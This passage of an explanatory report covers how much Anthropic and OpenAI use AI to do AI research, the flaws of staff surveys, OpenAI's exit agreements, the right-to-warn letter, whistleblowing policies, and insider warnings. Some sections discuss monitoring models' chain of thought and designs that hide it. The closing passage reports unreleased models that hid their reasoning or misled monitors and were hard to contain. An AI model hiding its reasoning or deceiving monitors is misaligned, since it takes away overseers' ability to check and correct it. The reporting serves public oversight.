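| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Anthropic's merged code | Share of code added to the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
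| Anthropic's staff poll | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, as 130 research staff estimated it | Median of about 4 times (March 2026) |
| OpenAI's agent-workdays | Running time of AI agents, in eight-hour days, per day of human work | Under 1 before June 2026, 3.1 in mid-August |

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale as running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, the AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

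Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, drawing on Slack messages and other internal records. A model may be too generous or too strict when it grades work done by models like itself.

The index can also make steady growth look sudden, because it counts only tasks that reach a threshold. Suppose a task counts as "led" once Claude does 80% of it, and Claude's share varies between tasks with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If its average share rose from 57% to 74%, the index would rise from about 1% to about 26%.

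The staff poll has a different problem, which is that employees who produce four times as much don't improve the company's models four times as fast. Researchers still have to test ideas on scarce computing power. Anthropic estimated that overall progress sped up by less than two times, and that doubling its pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in the previous six months, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and warned that its measurements are preliminary. An agent that spends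 eight hours on a dead end also adds a full day to the count of agent-workdays.

### Asking staff whether a model could replace a junior colleague

Anthropic has also deliberately collected employees' judgements of slow capability growth, which is rare. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 had a section on an internal survey. Much more is known about the early 2026 survey on Claude Opus 4.6, because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined it in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

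Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five people chose a higher one. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Because the model had passed most of the formal tests, this survey was the main evidence for the company's decision.

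METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It expected the company to correct this. METR also criticised the design:

- A person who saw a 45% chance had to tick the same box as one who saw almost none.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to rule a danger level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
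- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk.

METR also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Those tools are now old, but the trial shows that people can misjudge even the direction of an effect on their own work.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it would have one after three months of work on the tools. Anthropic held no follow-up conversations this time, though it suspected they would have lowered the numbers. It called the results consistent with a model that could not replace a junior colleague. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Mythos* that the company should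 have asked whether the results ruled out a model that could, and he thought they did not. The final decision rested mainly on the judgement of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched them work.

In their first answers, about the same share of staff expressed concern about Opus 4.6 (five of 16, or 31%) and Mythos Preview (five of 18, or 28%), even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview significantly more capable. The published results, however, show a rise from none of 16 to five of 18. Staff may have come to expect more of a junior researcher as the models improved, which would be a shifting baseline. The similar shares could also be due to chance. Five of 18 is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 10% and 53%, so surveys this small could easily miss a gradual rise. Asking the same people the same question about every model, and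 publishing their first answers, would make a trend easier to see.

### Why staff might miss the trend

Few employees see all of this evidence. A researcher may make a discovery without knowing how much it raised benchmark scores, and the person who plots those scores may not know what caused the jump. Security restrictions can further limit what employees see. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to higher-security research environments. Stix and colleagues likewise recommend limiting access to advanced internal models to those who need it. These are sensible precautions against theft and misuse, but they may mean that fewer employees see the most dangerous models.

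Employees can also lose their point of comparison. Anthropic's poll asked staff to compare their output with having no AI at all, which is a good baseline, instead of with the previous model. But one Anthropic employee reported not having written any code for about five months, and people in that position have to estimate their output without AI from memory. Still, the rise from under 1% to 26% took only six months, and most employees were there for all of it, unlike at NASA, where foam strikes became routine over 22 years.

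Agents now also handle requests for help that used to show staff what their colleagues were working on. OpenAI reports fewer posts in one of its main internal support channels, and one team that used to help researchers with their experiments has stopped holding sessions. An Anthropic employee described each request that goes to Claude as "a lost bid for human collaboration". The engineer who used to answer those requests would have heard what other teams were attempting and what kept going wrong.

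In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors check their actions and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of those reach a person.

Insiders can also raise false alarms. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, or different. Anthropic admits that it checked only the positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that staff had overlooked.

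Even an employee who sees the trend has nobody to accuse. If she told a regulator in October 2026 that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research, she would be repeating the company's own announcement. She could add new information by showing that the figure was wrong or that the company had not strengthened its safeguards accordingly.

### Do outsiders already know enough?

There is a good case that staff see gradual capability gains first, but outsiders can follow many of them too. Anthropic's summary of public tests shows models progressing from four-minute software tasks in March 2024 to 90-minute tasks a year later and 12-hour tasks a year after that. Companies also publish internal figures, and senior staff discuss the danger openly. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown the weekend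 the company released its research figures. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees.

Outsiders had better evidence about the risk from Opus 4.6 than the staff survey provided. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it based that conclusion on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

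That evidence existed because Opus 4.6 was public. When only staff and a few partners can use a model, there are no months of public use to examine. Public tests also can't measure the most capable models well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models master tests within months that were designed to last for years, and METR could put Mythos Preview's limit only at "at least" 16 hours. Public tests don't measure how much AI speeds up AI research, either. Outsiders learned that Claude's share had passed a quarter only afterward, although staff may not have had the number much earlier, since the index was a new prototype.

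Experts disagree about what the data means, so more of it would not settle every dispute. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a 2025 workshop, describes some observers who see AI's role in research as a sign that full automation is coming and others who see it as an ordinary extension of software tools. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). An employee who believed the speed had already doubled would be disputing an estimate, and her managers would have more data than she did.

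Staff have a clearer advantage over outsiders in judging safeguards, because companies choose which figures to publish. Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, but the figure covers a single week in July. The employees who run the computing jobs can tell whether that week was typical.

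## What kept AI company staff silent, and what did the right-to-warn letter ask for?

Staff who can tell that a company's published safety figure is misleading also need to be free to say so. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity, in some cases worth millions of dollars, if they didn't promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after a journalist exposed it. Less than three weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

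### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI employees often expect most of their pay to come as equity, or part ownership of the company. Equity vests in stages, becoming the employee's own, and staff tend to think of vested equity as salary they have already received. Because OpenAI isn't listed on a stock exchange, they usually can't sell their equity until the company arranges one of its occasional sales, called tender offers.

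On 17 May, Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI required departing staff to sign a nondisparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo had already refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. He joined the company in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his work included forecasting AI progress. He quit in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. According to the NZ Herald, his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and he was prepared to lose all of it. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the sum at about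 $2 million.

Most people signed. A second Vox report, published on 22 May and based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, showed how OpenAI had pressed them. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. OpenAI refused one employee's request for another week to review them, and warned another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing could affect their equity. After a third employee hired a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity but wrote that he would not be eligible for future tender offers, which would have left him with a stake he might never be able to sell.

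A threat like this doesn't have to be very credible to work. If an employee with $2 million in vested equity saw only a 5% chance of losing it, refusing to sign would still carry an expected loss of $100,000. She would have to weigh that against the freedom to criticise the company later, perhaps about something that had not happened yet.

### The reversal, and who knew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

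The documents that Vox published make this account harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter that gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the holding company that manages the equity. Those papers let the company cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed and decide who could take part in tender offers. Altman may have signed without reading every clause, but OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether the papers contradicted him.

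The question came up again in April 2025, when twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement, according to Fortune (2025). Markov knew the company first-hand, but by then he worked for a competitor, Anthropic.

OpenAI's executives took questions from staff on 22 May 2024. NBC Los Angeles reported that the company sent former employees a memo the next day, telling them it had not cancelled any vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the nondisparagement terms. If so, Kokotajlo kept his equity too. OpenAI also removed the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), it released most former employees from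 it, except those with mutual agreements, in which both sides promise not to criticise each other. Mutual agreements often come out of negotiated departures, so they may well bind senior people with a wide view of the company.

OpenAI's threat to take employees' equity could have kept them silent even if, as the company says, it never took any. The company had no reason to carry out the threat against employees who signed and kept quiet.

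### Why a ban on criticism matters most for slow danger

A nondisclosure agreement forbids a person to reveal confidential facts, while a nondisparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if every fact in it is public. Someone with evidence of a crime can take it to the authorities, and the law often overrides a contract that tries to stop her. But someone who has watched a safety practice decline usually has no crime to report. Her warning would be that testing used to be better and that she thinks it is now too weak, which a nondisparagement agreement forbids her to say.

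Suppose the company with the invented safety test, which lost 4% of its length every month, publishes the test's length with each new model. The length falls from 100 hours to 61 after one year and 37.5 after two. A former tester who helped choose the original length could write an article explaining why 37.5 hours is too short, without disclosing any secrets or accusing anyone of breaking a rule. The article would still break her agreement.

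The timing makes this worse, because a departing employee has seven days to decide whether to give up her right to comment on changes that may take years to become visible. If she leaves in month 12, the worst of the decline is still to come, and she will be one of the few people outside the company who remember the starting point.

A secret agreement also misleads outsiders. Suppose ten testers leave a company over two years, all having signed a lifelong ban on criticising it that they can't mention. A regulator who doesn't know about the ban might reasonably conclude from their silence that the company's testing is sound, even though their silence is not evidence either way.

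The agreements were probably not the only reason for silence. Most of the former employees whom OpenAI released from them do not seem to have criticised it publicly straight away. Some may have had no complaint. Others were still bound by the confidentiality agreements they had signed when they joined, and many still owned equity. Someone with $2 million in equity would lose about $20,000 if her criticism lowered the company's value by 1%, which is far less than she could have lost under the exit papers but still a reason to say nothing.

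Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and then publicly warned about the danger of AI. Staff there have to stay six months before any of their equity vests. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Leaving that early makes his motives easier to trust, but four months is a short time to observe a slow change.

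### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint about OpenAI with the SEC, and on 1 July 2024 they sent the agency's chair and commissioners a seven-page letter asking for an investigation. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the complaint public on 13 July.

The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could have led to penalties for staff who took concerns to regulators. The agreements allegedly required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any government whistleblower award, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024). They also made no exemption for reports to the SEC, according to Luskin's *OpenAI Whistleblowers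 File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024).

The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone from impeding a person's contact with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to impede such contact breaks the rule, and so does threatening to enforce one. So OpenAI's defence in May, that it had never carried out its threat, would not have been enough under this rule.

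An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. Removing those terms doesn't address a requirement to ask for consent before speaking to a regulator. OpenAI also said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with government agencies, according to Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Altman about the agreements on 1 August.

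The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but not whether it had opened an investigation. The agency normally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders may never learn what it decided. The visible result was that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024.

Even a successful complaint would have done little for someone worried about a slow decline, because the rule, like the SEC's awards, covers only possible violations of securities law, such as a company misleading investors about its testing.

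The same rule came up in a dispute at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, wrote a critical book about the company and took allegations to the Senate. According to Grassley, in *Grassley to Zuckerberg stop the secrecy end the war on whistleblowers*, she claimed that her severance agreement violated the SEC rule. Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting the book. On stage in London in late 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook and let the other speaker answer, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

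### The letter of 4 June 2024

Thirteen current and former employees signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, said the current staff feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Three leading AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

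The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public doesn't, have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell anyone else, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. But broad confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with the companies.

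They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those same bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
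4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle would have ruled out OpenAI's exit papers. The others would apply to a wide range of warnings, because the signatories wrote about "risk-related" concerns rather than violations. They chose this wording because, they complained, ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity". Most American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason, and whistleblower laws usually make an exception for people who report a breach of the law. In the invented examples from earlier, that exception could protect the engineer with the false certificate, but probably not her colleague who complains that human review has faded.

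The signatories also accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They agreed that once a company has an adequate process for raising concerns anonymously with its board, regulators and an independent body, staff should use it first. Until then, they said, staff should remain free to go to the public.

These conditions are easier to apply to a single violation than to a slow decline. If an employee reports a false certificate and the company releases the model anyway, the process has clearly failed. If she reports that testing is getting shorter, managers may thank her and promise a review while testing keeps getting shorter. Before he quit, Kokotajlo similarly urged Altman to put more resources into safety, and said that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. The signatories did not define failure, so an employee who reports a gradual decline would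 have to decide for herself when she had waited long enough.

### The replies, and the objection about trade secrets

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, welcomed rigorous debate and already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. A hotline could meet part of the letter's second principle, but the signatories also wanted a route to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They wanted staff to be able to verify that the process was anonymous instead of trusting the company.

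The main objection concerns confidentiality. Transformer reports that executives worry about companies becoming unmanageable, or about staff releasing trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. The third principle partly addresses this by protecting trade secrets. The fourth is less clear because it covers confidential information in general and does not mention trade secrets. A company could therefore fear that an employee unhappy with an internal decision would publish its training methods and call it a last resort.

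The conflict between warning and protecting trade secrets is harder to avoid when danger emerges slowly. Exposing a forged certificate may reveal no technical secrets, but to show that a model has been improving faster than its safeguards, an employee might need a year of internal test results and an explanation of what caused the gains, which could be among the company's most valuable secrets. For a similar reason, Anthropic published little of its evidence about what caused Claude Mythos Preview's rapid progress. An employee could share such material with a regulator or an independent reviewer without giving it to competitors, so the letter's second principle is more useful than its fourth for warnings about capability.

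Confidentiality also makes warnings less convincing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories' public charges looked thin and suggested that their agreements might have kept them from saying more. Readers could not tell whether the signatories had stronger evidence.

### Which companies have published their policies

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, started a campaign to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Of the six companies it examined, only OpenAI had done so. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had disclosed that they had policies but had not published them.

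AIWI's *AI Companies* asks for two levels of openness. At the first, a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, including who it protects, who investigates reports and whether staff can enforce their rights under it. At the second, the company publishes results, such as the number of reports, what happened to them and how many people left after reporting. None of the six companies had reached the second level. By comparison, 54% of about 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

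Published results would let outsiders spot trends that a hotline can miss when it handles calls one at a time, as at Wells Fargo. A low number of reports wouldn't necessarily be good news, though. AIWI cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 American companies, which found that companies with more reports paid fewer and smaller government fines.

In December 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its policy, probably within days. AIWI's table still listed only OpenAI in June 2026, so either Anthropic had not published its policy or AIWI had not updated the table. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs.

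One company responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it. He said AIWI had offered the company support before and after the campaign began.

### Can staff report a concern that alleges no violation?

At least two companies, OpenAI and xAI, say their whistleblowing policies explicitly cover credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy, including scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. They said this in reply to a questionnaire sent in 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The table compares some of their other answers.

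| Question | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the public read the policy? | Yes | No |
| Who can receive a report? | Board, compliance or risk officer, lawyers, human resources, an outside third party, authorities | Human resources, authorities |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes, with technical protections | No |
| Can investigators start without management's approval? | Yes | No |
| Can investigators consult AI experts? | Yes, inside the company | No arrangement |
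| Whom does the policy protect from retaliation? | Current employees and contractors | Current employees |
| Is there a deadline for answering a report? | No | No |

These are the companies' own answers, and the wording about concerns that violate no policy comes from the questionnaire. It is easier for a company to tick that box than to tell staff it wants to hear about declining standards. Transformer found OpenAI's published policy general, with few specific protections. It also objected that reports go through the company's legal team, whose job includes defending the company against complaints. OpenAI's answers list several other recipients, but an employee may not know which one will handle her report.

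xAI's safety framework lets employees report noncompliance anonymously, but in the questionnaire the company said that its whistleblowing policy did not provide for anonymous reports. It also did not tick the option for violations of its public safety framework. The company may have changed its rules between the two documents, or the framework may describe a separate channel. Either way, an employee might get a different answer about anonymous reporting depending on which document she read.

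Neither company listed former employees among the people it protects from retaliation, although the signatories had asked for them to be protected. This gap matters for slowly emerging danger because a former employee may be the only person who both remembers the old standard and no longer depends on the company for a salary. OpenAI told the institute that it now uses nondisparagement clauses only in mutual agreements. Its confidentiality clauses can still limit what staff say in public, though not what they report internally or to regulators.

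The lack of deadlines weakens the letter's last principle. If a policy promised a final answer within 90 days, an employee without one on day 91 would know that the process had failed and that she had reason to take her concern elsewhere. Without a deadline, a company can keep a complaint about shrinking tests under review indefinitely.

### Why insiders distrust internal channels

A written policy doesn't help an employee who is afraid to use it. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies and found that many did not know about or understand their company's whistleblowing system. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing, or that the system was a trap. One said even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed,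 and insiders who talk to a whistleblowing group may be more distrustful than their colleagues.

Subtle retaliation is especially hard to prove when the complaint is itself a matter of judgement. If a company fires an engineer the week after she reports a forged certificate, a court can compare the dates. If she complains about declining testing standards and her manager gradually gives her less interesting work, she would have to prove both gradual changes.

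According to one former insider, managers would automatically learn when an employee took training on how to report concerns. An employee who had found a forged document might accept that, since she would probably have to identify herself eventually. But an employee still deciding whether a year of small changes was worth reporting would reveal her doubts to her manager by taking the training.

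## What have AI company insiders reported, and was the danger slow or sudden?

Despite restrictive contracts and distrust of internal channels, many people inside AI companies have taken their concerns to the public since 2023. Their reports make it possible to check whether insiders warn about slow change or mainly about clear events. The check only works if the reports are sorted by what they claim happened, because a phrase like "not taking safety seriously" could refer to one launch or to years of decline. A report concerns:

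- a discrete act, if its main claim is about one product, decision, contract or event
- erosion of safety practice, if it says that testing, staffing, review or caution used to be better
- gradual capability gain, if it says that a company's models are outgrowing its ability to understand or control them
- a general forecast, if it says where AI is heading without describing a particular change inside a company

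A discrete act doesn't have to break a rule, so this category is wider than discrete wrongdoing. The table classifies sixteen well-known cases this way. Two fit no category because the insiders described security that had been poor all along, and the table lists these as standing weaknesses.

| Who spoke | Main claim | New facts that outsiders could check | Before or after harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
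| Shane Jones, Microsoft, 2023–24 | Discrete act: an image generator made violent and sexualised pictures | Yes, by using the product | After release | Microsoft updated some safety features |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2023–24 | Standing weakness in security | Few | After one break-in | OpenAI dismissed him, it says for another reason |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Erosion of safety culture | One: a public promise of computing power | Before | OpenAI dissolved his team |
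| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly OpenAI, August 2024 | Erosion: safety staff leaving | Yes: a head count | Before | No known change |
| William Saunders, formerly OpenAI, September 2024 | Standing weakness in security, plus a forecast | Few | Before | No known change |
| Steven Adler, formerly OpenAI, January 2025 | General forecast | No | Before | No known change |
| Anonymous insiders, OpenAI, April 2025 | Erosion: shorter safety tests | Yes: old and new durations | Before | OpenAI defended the shorter tests |
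| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, January 2026 | Discrete act: a planned "adult mode" | No, the plan was public | Before launch | OpenAI dismissed her, it says for another reason |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | General forecast | No | Before | No known change |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Discrete act: advertising in ChatGPT | No, the plan was public | Before | No known change |
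| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Discrete act: a Pentagon contract | Few | Before | No known change |
| Over 1,200 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | General forecast | No | After an AI break-in | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | General forecast | No | After several AI break-ins | Calls in Congress for new rules |
| Three OpenAI safety researchers, 2026 | Gradual capability gain: designs that are harder to monitor | Few | Before any known harm from the designs | OpenAI dismissed them, it says for another reason |
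| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Gradual capability gain | Few | After the break-ins | OpenAI said it was widening outside evaluation |
| More than two dozen sources, November 2026 | Gradual capability gain | Few | After the break-ins, before release | Calls in Congress for oversight |

Six of the sixteen reports concern slow change, more than one would expect if insiders noticed only clear breaches. But these are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the proportion could be quite different among all the concerns staff have raised. Only two of the six included figures for both the earlier and later states.

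### Reports of declining safety practice

Jan Leike led OpenAI's work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that over the past years safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He gave no earlier standard for measuring the decline.

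Journalists could check one part of Leike's complaint. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had led a "superalignment" team that studied how to control future systems more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, and Fortune later reported that the team never got it. The promise gave journalists a fixed standard to check against, as Citigroup's written lending rules had done for Bowen. OpenAI dissolved the team after both leaders left, so the immediate result was less of the work Leike thought the company was neglecting.

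Three months later, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of human-level AI and that only about 16 remained. The magazine named eight who had left since Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman. Each resignation was an ordinary personnel matter, so the group could shrink by about half without anyone deciding that it should. However, Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April, so he was counting from outside, and the total depends on whose job counts as safety work.

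The report closest to the invented example of a shrinking test appeared in the *Financial Times* in April 2025. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* summarises its claims that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and that testers had examined earlier versions of the models than the ones it released. Insiders recalled that testers of one previous model had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month period. They therefore gave the old and new testing times and a reason the cut mattered. A one-week test would have ended about seven weeks before testers found those capabilities.

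OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. If a machine can run in a day the checks that once took people a month, a shorter test is not necessarily weaker, and outsiders would need to know what each test covered. Efficiency is a less convincing explanation for the claim about earlier versions, because running a test faster does not make it a test of a different model.

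These insiders evidently noticed the change, but a fall from months to days over about two years is much easier to see than a 4% cut every month. The case therefore doesn't show that staff would have reported the early steps.

### Security that was never good enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo the year before. It argued that the company's security was far too weak to keep foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident he shared the memo with members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document about safety preparations, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything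 sensitive. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

*The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public, who learned of the break-in more than a year later because insiders talked to a reporter.

Aschenbrenner argued that security fell short of what the secrets were worth, not that it had declined. If a company's secrets become more valuable with each new model while its security stays the same, the danger grows, and an employee who looks only for security cuts would miss it.

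William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that there had been long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. OpenAI could check this claim in its own records, but outsiders could not. He also forecast that human-level AI might arrive in as little as three years. Nobody has reported that an employee stole a model in this way, so the warning came before any known harm.

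### Models that outgrow control

Since late 2024, AI companies have built reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Staff can check this written reasoning, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model is cheating or breaking rules. Newer designs could let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Each version might leave only a little less to read, so no single model would mark the point at which people could no longer follow the reasoning.

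Three OpenAI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said they had raised such concerns inside the company. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* article, describes how Balesni and colleagues wrote a proposal in August 2026 that companies should agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", though he too was concerned about a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

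OpenAI investigated the leak, examined researchers' phones and dismissed all three. It says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher its investigators suspected of the leak, and that he removed company secrets from the version he sent. Greenblatt denies being the source. Korbak says colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties.

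Like Aschenbrenner's, the dispute concerns documents that staff shared with outside experts. An employee may need outside experts more for a slow danger than for a forged certificate, because she has to find out whether a trend is serious before she can report it.

The three researchers gave much of what one would want from an early warning. They described how the danger would develop, raised it before the new designs had caused any known harm, and used internal channels. OpenAI's research leaders even say they agree that the industry should preserve the ability to monitor models. But the public still doesn't know how much harder the newest models are to monitor, because their designs are among the company's most closely guarded secrets. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees', but it excluded model architectures from what employees should share with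 them. A researcher worried about an architecture would therefore have to leave out the fact most central to her concern, even when talking to an auditor her employer had invited.

David Robinson gave a broader warning. He worked at OpenAI for about three and a half years, helped to draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. In October 2026 he resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported. OpenAI releases a system, finds its problems and then strengthens the safeguards. Robinson objected that the failures this method allows become more serious as models become more capable. His argument would hold even if OpenAI were as careful as ever, since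 the same care may be too little for a more capable model.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Robinson described the problem as cultural, which is hard to check. The safety reports he worked on offer a more solid test, because OpenAI published one with each major launch and anyone could compare them to see whether the testing they describe grew as fast as the models did.

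The most direct report of gradual capability gain came in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, relied on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models.

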